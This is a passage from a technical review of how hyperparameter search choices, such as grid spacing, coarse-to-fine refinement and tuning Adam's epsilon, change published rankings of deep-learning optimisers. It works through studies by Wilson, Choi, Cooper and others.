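| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.03 | 0.503 | 0.520 | A |
| Doublings from 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.502 | 0.520 | A |

B wins on the grid of powers of ten because its best step size happens to be one of them. Both optimisers had the same spacing and could have had the same number of trials. Running more seeds would not remove the error, because it comes from the grid and would recur in every run.

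If h is the distance between neighbours on the log₁₀ scale, using a grid worsens an optimiser's result by at most ch²/4. With c = 0.2, this maximum is 0.05 for powers of ten, 0.0125 for half-powers and 0.0045 for doublings. The grid can reverse the ranking of two optimisers only if the true gap between them is smaller than the maximum. Halving h cuts the maximum to a quarter but takes about twice as many trials. If the best value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbours on the logarithmic scale, the average error is a third of the maximum.

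Real curves are usually less regular, since performance can collapse abruptly near the stability limit. The value of c can also differ between optimisers, so with the same grid, an optimiser that is twice as sensitive can lose twice as much.

### Extending the grid when the best value lies at an end

If the largest or smallest step size on a grid performs best, the true optimum may lie outside the grid. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues started with five logarithmically spaced step sizes and extended the grid whenever the best one was at either end.

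In their example, the initial grid is 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If 2 performs best, they try 4, and keep doubling until performance stops improving. The same procedure works downwards if 0.125 performs best. A run that diverges counts as worse, so the upward search stops at the stability limit, if not before.

The rule would probably have revealed the problem in Lu and colleagues' momentum experiment, where a grid that stopped at 0.1 would have hidden momentum's advantage. It also makes the starting range less important, because it shifts a badly placed grid towards the optimum.

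When the best value has a worse neighbour on each side, the true optimum lies between those neighbours, provided that the curve has a single dip and chance has not changed the order. The neighbours can still be far apart. Wilson and colleagues published 19 lists of step sizes, with between 5 and 13 values each, and the winner is inside the range in every one. But many of the lists are unevenly spaced:

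| Workload and optimiser | Winner | Next value up | Next value down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| *War and Peace*, RMSProp (an adaptive method related to Adam) | 0.0005 | 0.000625 | 0.0001 |

Grids that satisfy the boundary rule can still differ in how finely they tune the optimisers. For SGD on CIFAR-10, the step sizes on either side of the best one are half and twice its value, so the true optimum is within a factor of about 1.4 of a value tried. For RMSProp on *War and Peace*, the next step size below the best one is five times smaller, so the optimum could be a factor of 2.2 from the nearest value tried.

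The software's default step sizes would have been a poor guide to the range. On CIFAR-10, SGD's default of 0.001 was 500 times smaller than its best step size, and RMSProp's default of 0.01 was 33 times larger than its best. Both defaults lay outside the ranges that Wilson and colleagues tried.

### Searching coarsely, then finely

A fine grid over the whole plausible range requires many training runs, so many researchers start with a coarse grid and add values only around the step size that performed best.

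Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, compared SGD and Adam on two image and three language workloads, tuning the step size separately for each batch size. They started with powers of ten, for example from 0.00001 to 1, then added half-powers around the best region, such as 0.001 to 0.1. In this example, the second stage adds two values, 0.0032 and 0.032, for a total of eight, whereas half-powers over the full range would have required eleven. They used the same grid density for all workloads.

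Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, used the same two-stage grid but sometimes overrode its choice. In some settings, the run with the lowest final loss oscillated so much during training that its loss rose above its starting value. They then used the next smaller step size, a factor of 3.2 lower on a grid of half-powers, which performed similarly and was more stable. Such an override needs to apply to every optimiser in the comparison, because a less stable optimiser could otherwise be judged on a lucky final loss.

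A finer second stage appears in Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*. Zeroth-order optimisers estimate the gradient by changing the weights slightly at random and measuring how the loss changes, which saves memory. Dbouk and colleagues used them to adapt language models to new tasks. Their coarse grid consisted of 1 and 5 times each power of ten from 0.000001 to 0.1, eleven values in all. They then tried every whole-number multiple of a power of ten between the winner's two neighbours. If 0.0001 wins, its neighbours are 0.00005 and 0.0005, and the new values are

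0.00006, 0.00007, 0.00008, 0.00009, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004

When the best value on the coarse grid is not at either end, the second stage adds seven values, so the search takes 18 step sizes in total. The optimum can then be at most a factor of 1.4 from the nearest value, compared with 2.2 on the coarse grid. Covering the full range this finely would take 46 step sizes.

The refinement changed most of the results. Dbouk and colleagues published the final step sizes of four optimisers on nine combinations of model and task. They trained only a small set of added weights. The optimisers were ZO-SGD and ZO-Adam, the zeroth-order forms of SGD and Adam; R-AdaZO, a variant of ZO-Adam; and their own method, MEAZO, which rescales all weights by one shared number.

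| Optimiser | Range of final step sizes | Final values missing from the coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | 0.00004 to 0.0002 | 4 of 9 |
| ZO-Adam | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | 9 of 9 |
| R-AdaZO | 0.00005 to 0.0001 | 5 of 9 |
| MEAZO | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | 9 of 9 |

The coarse first-stage grid contained ZO-SGD's final step size in five of the nine cases and ZO-Adam's in none. In four cases ZO-Adam's final step size was 0.0002, twice the nearest coarse value. Optimiser A had the same kind of bad luck with the grid in the worked example.

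However, the bias may not have favoured ZO-SGD. A coarse search would have missed ZO-Adam's best step size more often, but ZO-Adam would have lost less each time, because Dbouk and colleagues also found that ZO-SGD's performance deteriorated faster away from its best step size, especially at larger values. The comparison needed a precise search because the two optimisers' final scores differed by less than one point in all nine cases. Dbouk and colleagues concluded that well-tuned ZO-SGD performs about as well as the adaptive methods, contrary to earlier claims, and a coarse search would have given weaker support for that conclusion.

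Coarse-to-fine search can also end with different resolutions for different optimisers. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, combined it with the boundary rule when they compared a new optimiser, generalised SignSGD, with several others. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

| Optimiser | Winner | Neighbouring values | Largest distance to the nearest value tried |
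|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0009 | 0.0007 and 0.001 | 1.1 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.07 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Generalised SignSGD | 0.0002 | 0.0001 and 0.0005 | 1.6 |
| SGD with gradient clipping | 0.5 | 0.1 and 1 | 2.2 |

Generalised SignSGD reached a test accuracy of 88.35 per cent and Adam reached 88.23 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty of either figure. If the finer search around Adam's best step size made any difference, it favoured Adam over Generalised SignSGD. SGD with clipping reached a lower accuracy of 86.77 per cent, but its search was the coarsest, so its result is the most likely to change with a finer grid.

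Spacing step sizes by equal differences does little harm near the best one. On a language workload, Crawshaw and colleagues tried step sizes from 10 to 70 in increments of 10 for SGD with clipping and chose 50. The neighbouring values, 40 and 60, are only about 20 to 25 per cent away.

A coarse-to-fine search works only if the coarse winner is in the right region. If the curve has two dips, or an unlucky seed gives a poor result at the best coarse value, the second stage refines the wrong part of the range. Refinement also stops being useful once the loss differs less between neighbouring step sizes than between repeated runs at the same step size. In the worked example, going from half-powers to doublings reduces the largest possible error by 0.008. If the loss varies by 0.02 between seeds, a single run at each value cannot reliably find that improvement.

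### Converting between two forms of momentum

Step sizes for M-SGD, which averages past gradients, are larger than those for classical momentum, which sums them. The exact factor follows from the two update rules, with the classical form first:

uₜ = β uₜ₋₁ + gₜ, with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α uₜ

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ, with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α′ mₜ

Suppose that both start at zero and receive the same gradients. If mₜ₋₁ = (1 − β) uₜ₋₁, then

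mₜ = β(1 − β) uₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ = (1 − β) uₜ

The relation holds at the start and each step preserves it, so it holds throughout. The two rules make identical updates if α′(1 − β) = α, or

α′ = α/(1 − β)

At β = 0.9 the factor is 10, so M-SGD's best step size of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST corresponds to 0.01 in the classical form. At β = 0.99 the factor is 100.

M-SGD differs slightly from the classical form early in training because Balles and Hennig divide the average by 1 − βᵗ, as Adam does. With a step size of 0.1, its first update is 0.1 times the gradient, whereas the classical form with a step size of 0.01 moves by 0.01 times the gradient. The difference falls below 1 per cent after 44 steps.

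The conversion is exact for two forms of the same rule but does not extend to different rules, such as two versions of sign descent with momentum. Balles and Hennig take the sign of the averaged gradient, so each weight moves by exactly α per step. Kunstner and colleagues take the sign of each gradient and add up the signs in a running sum. At β = 0.9, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign eventually moves by 10α per step, but a weight whose gradient alternates in sign moves by much less, so no constant factor makes the two methods equivalent.

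No fixed factor relates plain SGD to SGD with momentum either. Wilson and colleagues found the same best step size for both on CIFAR-10 (0.5) and on *War and Peace* (1). On two sentence-parsing tasks, the best step size with momentum was smaller than for plain SGD, by a factor of 2 on one and 50 on the other. Not all libraries use the same formula for momentum, so a published step size is hard to reuse without the exact formula. This may also explain part of the variation, since the experiments used three libraries.

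### Why one shared grid is unfair

Giving every optimiser the same list of step sizes can be unfair because their best values can differ widely. On *War and Peace*, the best step size is 3 for M-SGD and 0.003 for Adam. A shared grid from 0.0001 to 0.01 would include Adam's best value, but its largest step size would be 300 times smaller than M-SGD's best. A grid from 0.1 to 10 would include M-SGD's best value, but its smallest step size would be about 33 times larger than Adam's best.

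A single grid wide enough for both optimisers wastes trials. Doubling the step size from 0.0001 to 10 takes 18 values, most of which are useless for any one optimiser. Six values spread evenly over the same range are a factor of ten apart, which is coarse enough to produce the reversal in the worked example.

Starting each optimiser's grid at its own stability limit avoids this waste. The grids can still use the same ratio between neighbouring step sizes and the same rule for extension and refinement. Even then, the best step size may fall on a grid point for one optimiser and between two points for another, so when the results are close, both optimisers need a finer search around their best grid points.

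### How the AdaBound experiments tuned each optimiser

The original experiments with AdaBound, an optimiser that begins like Adam and gradually turns into SGD with momentum, show how hard it can be to judge unequal tuning. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Dynamic Bound of Learning Rate*, introduced it together with AMSBound, which applies the same idea to a variant of Adam called AMSGrad. They adopted the five-value grid and boundary rule of Wilson and colleagues for the established methods, but not for their own:

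| Optimiser | Initial step sizes | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | 100, 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01, followed by finer tuning | Momentum constant of 0.9 where used |
| Adagrad | 0.05, 0.01, 0.005, 0.001, 0.0005 | Recommended starting value for its accumulator |
| Adam and AMSGrad | 0.01, 0.005, 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0001 | β₁ of 0.9 or 0.99, β₂ of 0.99 or 0.999 |
| AdaBound and AMSBound | 0.001 only | Adam's defaults |

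The initial grid has 20 combinations for Adam and one for AdaBound. Taken at face value, this puts AdaBound at a disadvantage, and its good results seem to support Luo and colleagues' claim that it is insensitive to its hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network, AdaBound and AMSBound beat SGD with momentum by about 1 percentage point in test accuracy.

However, AdaBound also has a second step size inside its formula. AdaBound forces Adam's multiplier for each weight, α/√v, to stay between two bounds:

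lower bound = 0.1 − 0.1/((1 − β₂)t + 1)

upper bound = 0.1 + 0.1/((1 − β₂)t)

With β₂ = 0.999, the multiplier can range from 0.009 to 1.1 at step 100, from 0.05 to 0.2 at step 1,000, and from 0.091 to 0.11 at step 10,000. Late in training, the multiplier is therefore close to 0.1 for every weight, and the initial step size of 0.001 has little influence.

Luo and colleagues report that SGD also needed a step size of 0.1 on ResNet-34, but this is not equivalent to AdaBound's final step size of 0.1. In their notation, SGD with momentum uses a running sum of gradients, while AdaBound uses a running average, as Adam does. With β₁ = 0.9, the average is a tenth of the sum, so AdaBound's final 0.1 corresponds to a step size of 0.01 for SGD with momentum.

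It is unclear how much tuning went into AdaBound's built-in 0.1. Luo and colleagues tried other final values and other speeds of convergence and found that neither mattered much. The same 0.1 also worked on their language workload, where SGD's best step size was 10, which is evidence that they did not fit the constant to one image benchmark. But AdaBound's count of one excludes any trials that went into designing the bounds.

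Luo and colleagues chose the settings for the established methods by lowest final training loss, then compared the optimisers largely on test performance. SGD with momentum might have scored higher on the test set with a different step size from the same grid. The 1-point lead could therefore come from AdaBound's bounds, from how the other optimisers were tuned, or from both. Separating these explanations would require tuning AdaBound's initial and final step sizes on separate logarithmic grids, with the same spacing, boundary rule and selection criterion as for SGD and Adam.

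## Which other hyperparameters are tuned, and over what ranges

Besides the step size, a researcher can tune momentum's β, Adam's β₁, β₂ and ε, and the settings of the step-size schedule. Researchers rarely tune all of these, and in the late 2010s two groups who made different choices reached opposite conclusions about SGD and Adam on the same network and dataset.

### The 2017 ranking

Wilson and colleagues compared SGD, with and without momentum, against the adaptive methods Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam. They tuned the initial step size and how it decayed during training, which they had found to matter most. They left all other hyperparameters at the software library's defaults, including ε, which they regarded as a safeguard against division by zero.

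The clearest result came from VGG, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. SGD reached a test error of 7.65 per cent, while the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60 per cent. Results varied by less than 0.2 points between seeds, so chance cannot explain the gap of almost 2 points.

The gaps on language workloads were often smaller. SGD had the lowest test loss on *War and Peace*, but RMSProp's was nearly as low. On one of the two sentence-parsing tasks, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. On the other, Adam did worst on held-out data. Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD, even when their training loss is the same or lower.

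### A wider search removes the gap

Choi and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. They first tuned only the initial step size, on the original grid, and RMSProp and Adam again had higher test error than SGD and momentum.

They then tuned the momentum constant for SGD with momentum, and ε for RMSProp and Adam, along with the step size. They ran 24 random trials per optimiser to find a suitable search space, then 16 more within it. This time all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. The decay schedule was the same as before, so it cannot explain the change.

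Adam's final search range for ε was unusually high, from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, at least fourteen orders of magnitude above the default of 10⁻⁸.

However, the gap also closed without such values. In a separate experiment with their own code, Choi and colleagues left ε and the other constants at the values Wilson and colleagues had used, and tuned only the initial step size and a schedule that lowered it linearly. All four optimisers again reached the same test error, within the error bars. The 2017 ranking on this workload therefore depended on the schedule as well as on ε.

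### The DeepOBS ranking

In *DEEPOBS*, Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) introduced a collection of standard workloads for comparing optimisers, with baseline results for SGD, momentum and Adam on eight of them. They tried 36 step sizes between 0.00001 and 100, each about 1.6 times the one before. This search was much finer than most, but they tuned only the step size, leaving the momentum constant at 0.99 and Adam's other constants at their defaults.

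No optimiser won everywhere. These are four of the baseline results in *DeepOBS*, averaged over ten seeds:

| Workload | Score | SGD | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (higher is better) | 57.06% | 60.33% | 56.15% |
| *War and Peace* | Accuracy (higher is better) | 62.07% | 61.30% | 61.23% |
| MNIST, image generation | Loss (lower is better) | 38.46 | 52.93 | 27.83 |
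| Fashion-MNIST, image generation | Loss (lower is better) | 23.80 | 59.23 | 23.07 |

The momentum results on the two image-generation workloads show that fixing a hyperparameter can make an optimiser perform worse. On Fashion-MNIST, momentum with β fixed at 0.99 had a loss of 59.23, compared with 23.80 for SGD. Momentum with β = 0 is identical to SGD, so a search that included β = 0 could have matched SGD's loss. The best step size for momentum on that workload was also the smallest on the grid, so a smaller one might have worked better.

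Choi and colleagues re-ran the CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace* workloads. When they tuned only a constant step size, Adam did worse than momentum on CIFAR-100 and SGD was slightly ahead on *War and Peace*, the same order Schneider and colleagues had found. When they tuned the schedule and all the optimisers' constants, Adam did better than momentum and momentum did better than SGD on both workloads.

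On *War and Peace*, the wider search also had more trials per optimiser (100 instead of 10), so the reversal there reflects a larger budget as well as a larger search space. All three optimisers had the same budget in each search.

### Inclusion relations between optimisers

Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this order. Some update rules can imitate others, and they call this an inclusion relation. Let Hₜ be the history of a run up to step t, meaning all the weights, losses and gradients so far. Let M(Hₜ, φₜ) be the weights that rule M produces next with hyperparameters φₜ. Rule N includes rule M, written M ⊆ N, if for every choice of φ there is a sequence of settings ψ¹, ψ², … such that

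N(Hₜ, ψₜⁱ) → M(Hₜ, φₜ) as i → ∞

for every step t and every history. In other words, N can copy any version of M as closely as desired. The settings may change from step to step, as they do under a schedule.

Momentum includes SGD exactly, since β can be set to 0. Adam includes momentum only in the limit of large ε. To imitate momentum with step size η and constant β:

1. Set β₁ = β. Adam's running average is then mₜ = (1 − β)uₜ, where uₜ is momentum's running sum.
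2. Set Adam's step size to αₜ = εη(1 − βᵗ)/(1 − β). The factor 1 − βᵗ cancels Adam's correction for starting its average at zero.
3. Put both into Adam's update. The change in the weight becomes

αₜm̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) = ηuₜ · ε/(√v̂ₜ + ε) = ηuₜ / (1 + √v̂ₜ/ε)

4. Let ε grow. The ratio √v̂ₜ/ε goes to zero and the change approaches ηuₜ, which is momentum's update.

A large ε therefore switches off the feature that distinguishes Adam from momentum, its separate scaling of each weight. Suppose the typical gradient, √v̂, is 0.01 for weight A and 0.0001 for weight B. Adam multiplies each weight's averaged gradient by α/(√v̂ + ε). The table leaves out α, which is the same for both weights:

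| ε | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 9,999 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 1.01 |

At the default ε, B's multiplier is 100 times A's, which compensates for B's smaller gradients. At ε = 1, the two multipliers are almost equal, as in SGD and momentum. Intermediate values mix these two behaviours, so ε can be worth tuning even if neither extreme is best.

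The multipliers also shrink as ε grows, so the step size α has to grow with it. Once the starting correction has faded, imitating momentum requires α/ε = η/(1 − β). For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 the ratio is 0.1, so an ε of one million needs an α of 100,000. With Adam's usual α of 0.001, the steps would be 100 million times too small, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that large ε does not work. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues searched over ε and α/ε instead of ε and α, using a logarithmic scale for both.

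Among other adaptive methods, RMSProp with momentum includes momentum, and NAdam, which combines Adam with a variant called Nesterov momentum, includes that variant. Adam, NAdam and RMSProp do not include one another, so the theory gives no basis for ranking them.

The role of ε also limits a theoretical result of Wilson and colleagues. They constructed a classification problem with labels y of +1 and −1. One feature equals the label, two features are always 1, and each training example has additional features that no other example shares. Adaptive methods give the first three features equal weights, so their prediction for a new example is proportional to y + 2, which is positive for both labels. They therefore label every new example positive, while SGD makes no mistakes. Choi and colleagues point out that this analysis ignores ε. With a large enough ε, Adam would behave like momentum,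 which finds the same solution as SGD here.

### Unlimited and limited tuning

If optimiser N includes optimiser M, meaning that some settings of N's hyperparameters reproduce M, then N's best score after unlimited tuning is at least as good as M's, because N's settings cover everything M can do. If N can only approximate M, it can still get as close to M's best score as desired.

This guarantee applies only to the score used for tuning, and only if the relevant hyperparameters are free to vary. Momentum with β fixed at 0.99 does not include SGD, and Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ does not include momentum. The rankings in the 2017 and 2019 experiments therefore do not contradict the theory.

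With a limited number of trials, the more general optimiser can lose because its good settings are harder to find. Suppose good settings fill 20 per cent of momentum's search space but only 2 per cent of Adam's. Ten random trials have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one good setting for momentum, but only an 18 per cent chance for Adam. With 100 trials, Adam's chance rises to 87 per cent. The practical question is whether inclusion relations still predict the results with a realistic number of trials.

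### How Choi and colleagues searched

Choi and colleagues tested this on four main workloads with six optimisers: SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum, RMSProp, Adam and NAdam. They also used three workloads to re-examine the earlier comparisons. For each optimiser on each workload, they first searched a wide space, used the results to choose a narrower one, and ran the final search there.

They drew settings quasi-randomly, which spreads them more evenly than ordinary random sampling, and selected the trial with the lowest validation error. They did not count trials whose loss became infinite, so an optimiser that often diverged received extra attempts.

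The table gives the number of trials per optimiser in the widest final search and the range searched for Adam's ε. ImageNet is a large photograph collection, LM1B is a text collection of about a billion words, and the transformer is the type of network used in today's language models.

| Workload | Trials | Final range for Adam's ε |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² |
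| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10⁻³ to 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 10⁻² to 10² |
| Transformer, LM1B | 50 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10² to 10⁶ |
| Recurrent network, *War and Peace* | 100 | 1 to 10⁴ |

None of these ranges contains the default of 10⁻⁸, and they differ so much that no single narrow range would have suited all seven workloads. Choi and colleagues sometimes misjudged the range. For Adam with ResNet-32, their first search covered ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, which does not overlap with the final range.

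On the four main workloads, no optimiser did worse, within the error bars, than any optimiser it includes as a special case. This held for validation error, test error and the number of steps needed to reach a target error. The differences varied widely in size. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, all six optimisers performed about equally well. With the transformer, Adam reached the target in 60 per cent as many steps as momentum, and matched SGD's final result in a quarter as many steps as SGD.

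The best values of ε across the four workloads spanned ten orders of magnitude. In the most extreme example that Choi and colleagues highlight, NAdam reached 77.1 per cent validation accuracy on ImageNet with ε = 9,475. The best published result with momentum and similar image processing was 76.5 per cent.

NAdam's scaling of individual weights is unlikely to explain that result. With ε = 9,475, a typical gradient of 1 changes the denominator by about 0.01 per cent, so NAdam was practically Nesterov momentum. The final search spaces also differed in label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers and was set to 0.1 for NAdam and zero for Nesterov momentum. These other settings could therefore explain NAdam's lead over the published momentum result, and any lead over Nesterov momentum.

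### Whether Adam with a very large ε is still Adam

One objection is that the wider search changes what is being compared. Schmidt and colleagues describe the boundary between a tunable hyperparameter and a fixed part of the design as fuzzy, and give Adam's ε as an example. Like Choi and colleagues, they treat Adam with only the step size tuned and Adam with all four constants tuned as different optimisers. The first is easy to tune but may be limited, while the second is powerful but hard to tune. In their own benchmark, they tuned α, β₁ and β₂ and kept ε fixed.

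The disagreement is over whether a ranking should use Adam with ε tuned or with ε fixed. If Adam matches momentum on VGG only because a large ε makes it behave like momentum, a practitioner learns little about whether scaling each weight's update separately is useful. But the experiment still shows that a practitioner who is willing to tune ε can choose Adam without accepting a worse result.

A second objection is practical. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that an inclusion relation does not show how easily anyone can find the settings that make the general optimiser better. They add that Choi and colleagues chose search spaces by hand for each dataset, which is far from realistic automated tuning. Because Choi and colleagues compared only the best attainable performance, Teja S and colleagues regard the comparison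 as having a theoretically infinite budget. The count of 50 or 100 trials excludes the first searches and the experience that informed them.

Teja S and colleagues propose defining an optimiser as an update rule together with its search space, a probability distribution over its hyperparameters that stays the same for every dataset. Ideally, the optimiser's inventors would specify both. Under this definition, Adam with ε tuned over 10⁻⁷–10⁻³ on one workload and over 10⁶–10¹⁰ on another would count as two different optimisers. A single range covering both would span seventeen orders of magnitude, and most trials would miss the useful part.

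Choi and colleagues' own survey of the literature partly supports this objection. Most papers that compared optimisers left ε at its default, and they found only one that tried a broad range of values. Some well-known models were trained with other values: 10⁻⁶ with Adam for the language model RoBERTa, 10⁻³ with RMSProp for the image network EfficientNet, and 1 for a version of the Inception image network. Practitioners therefore do sometimes tune ε, but even the largest of these values is a million times smaller than the lower end of the range for VGG.

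The objections are weaker against the VGG experiment with the tuned schedule, where Adam caught up with ε at its default, and stronger on CIFAR-100, where the final range for ε started at 100. Choi and colleagues recommend tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters if tens of runs or more are possible, and ask researchers who fix ε at 10⁻⁸ to justify the choice.

### Mapping the results with a multiverse analysis

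A researcher could also report how the ranking of optimisers changes across a search space instead of only comparing the best settings. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) adapts a method from psychology, called multiverse analysis, for this purpose. Researchers list the reasonable choices for a study, repeat it under many combinations of them, and examine which conclusions still hold.

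Running every combination would take too much compute, so Bell and colleagues fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the runs they had. The model predicts the result at untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then chose new runs that would most reduce the total uncertainty. This search also explores regions with poor results, whereas an ordinary search concentrates on the settings that look best.

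The method was applied to the VGG experiment on CIFAR-10, with a search space of two dimensions, a step size from 0.0001 to 1 and an ε from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. The outcome measured at each of 96 points was the test accuracy of SGD with momentum minus that of Adam.

SGD with momentum outperformed Adam over a broad range of step sizes starting at about 0.001, and Adam did better at smaller step sizes. The step size explained almost all of the variation in the difference in performance between the two, and ε explained practically none. Bell and colleagues concluded that ε is unlikely to be the most useful hyperparameter to add to a small search.

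This result does not contradict Choi and colleagues, because the smallest ε in their final range was ten orders of magnitude above the largest that Bell and colleagues tried. Adam never comes close to momentum within the lower range that Bell and colleagues searched.

The step size has a strong effect because the map compares both optimisers at the same step size. In Balles and Hennig's experiments on CIFAR-10, momentum's best step size was 50 times Adam's. A map with a separate step-size axis for each optimiser would show more clearly which one is better after tuning.

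Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the search space is itself a choice. They argue that stating its dimensions and bounds makes the assumptions visible and lets others extend it. For example, the gap between the two ranges for ε is easy to spot only because both groups published their bounds.

### How a search space can support either conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, studied the problem more formally and repeated the VGG experiment. With Adam's other constants at their defaults, SGD and momentum did better than Adam. When they tuned ε as well, all the optimisers performed about equally well. Significance tests could not detect this problem, because error bars show the variation between runs within a search space, not the effect of choosing that space.

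They call this hyperparameter deception, although it can happen without any intent to deceive. To analyse the worst case, they imagine a demon who wants a researcher to believe a particular claim p, such as "SGD is better than Adam". The demon can choose search spaces and seeds, run searches and delete unwanted results, but has only a limited time t. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe if

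¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

Here Bp means that the researcher concludes p, and ◇ₜ means that the demon can bring something about within an expected time t. The formula rules out any procedure that would let the demon lead the researcher to either p or not-p. The two versions of the VGG experiment show that an ordinary grid search fails this test.

In principle, a sceptical researcher can always satisfy it by concluding p only if the results support p and the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite within time t. The demon cannot then make this researcher conclude p in one case and not-p in another, because the first conclusion requires that the demon could not produce results supporting not-p within t, and the second requires that it could.

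This rule is difficult to apply, because nobody can check every search the demon might run. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a version of random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it separately. They prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. No setting may be more than e^γ times as likely under one of them as under another.

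The number of trials the researcher needs depends heavily on γ. Suppose each group has ten trials and the demon has time for 10,000 trials. With γ = 0.1, the researcher needs 53 groups, or 530 trials, far fewer than the demon. With γ = 1, the researcher needs about 4,700 groups, or 47,000 trials. If the ranges of two permitted distributions do not overlap, γ is infinite and the theorem gives no protection. This happens in the dispute over ε, where one range is around the default and the other runs from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. Researchers would first have to agree on roughly where to search.

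Cooper and colleagues also tested a looser version on VGG. They first raised Adam's range for ε until performance began to deteriorate, which gave a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They then ran 200 trials per optimiser, drew 10,000 small random samples of the results, and recorded each sample's majority verdict on the claim that SGD or momentum performs better than Adam.

| Comparison | Draws rejecting the claim | Conclusion at a 75% threshold | At 80% | At 90% |
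|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 78.8% | SGD is not better | None | None |
| Momentum and Adam | 83.2% | Momentum is not better | Momentum is not better | None |

The thresholds make the degree of scepticism explicit, and a strict reader would draw no conclusion from either comparison. But the test provides little information about Adam as most people use it. With ε above 10¹⁰, Adam is almost exactly momentum, so momentum would not be expected to be clearly better. The theorem does not cover this version either, because the theorem requires all groups to agree.

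It is easier to adopt their practical advice, which is that researchers should explain how they chose their search spaces and extend each range until performance starts to get worse.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The experiments on VGG and small recurrent networks are now mainly of historical interest, but the finding about ε has since reappeared in work on language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns which internal parts of a model are responsible for its outputs. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam did worse than SGD when the parts were as small as single neurons. Adam matched SGD once ε was tuned together with the step size, as Choi and colleagues recommend, and the best ε was 0.01. The suggested explanation is that Adam's scaling removes useful information about gradient size, which a larger ε preserves.

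For training language models themselves, there is evidence that very small values of ε are interchangeable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports tests of Adam-Mini, a variant of Adam that uses less memory, on a model with 520 million parameters. Starting from one good configuration, the tests changed a single hyperparameter at a time:

| Change | Final loss |
|---|---|
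| None (ε = 10⁻²⁵, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.98, 2,000 warm-up steps) | 3.272 |
| ε raised to 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.273 |
| β₂ lowered to 0.9 | 3.279 |
| β₁ raised to 0.95 | 3.276 |
| β₁ raised to 0.98 | 8.024 |
| Step size doubled | 7.859 |
| Warm-up shortened to 1,000 steps | 7.042 |

Raising ε by fifteen orders of magnitude changed the loss by 0.001, while raising β₁ to 0.98 or halving the warm-up ruined the run. In this setting, tuning ε below 10⁻¹⁰ would waste trials, and the warm-up deserves more attention. The tests did not include the much larger values of ε that helped in the earlier experiments, so those might still help here.

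*Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) studies Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales gradients with matrices instead of one number per weight. It widens each search range until the results form a U-shaped curve around the best value, much as Cooper and colleagues recommend. It tunes the step size, β₁ and β₂ first, in factors of two, and then ε, usually in factors of ten. Tuning ε last takes fewer trials, but it could miss combinations in which a large ε needs a much larger step size. In the smaller experiments, ε stayed at its default for AdamW, a form of Adam that is standard for language models.

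Other papers hold more hyperparameters fixed. *Preconditioned Norms* (2025) describes its random search as a way to ensure a fair comparison between AdamW and two newer optimisers on a small Shakespeare workload. The search covers the step size, batch size and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). β₁ and β₂ stay at 0.9 and 0.999, and the published settings do not include ε. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) uses separate step-size grids to compare Adam and SGD on language models, but fixes Adam's β₁ and β₂ at common values in each experiment.

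When an optimiser loses a comparison with some of its hyperparameters fixed, the fixed values may be the reason, as they were for Adam on CIFAR-100. If Adam beats a thoroughly tuned SGD even with its own β₁, β₂ and ε fixed, tuning them too could only increase its lead, given enough trials.

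## How many trials each optimiser gets

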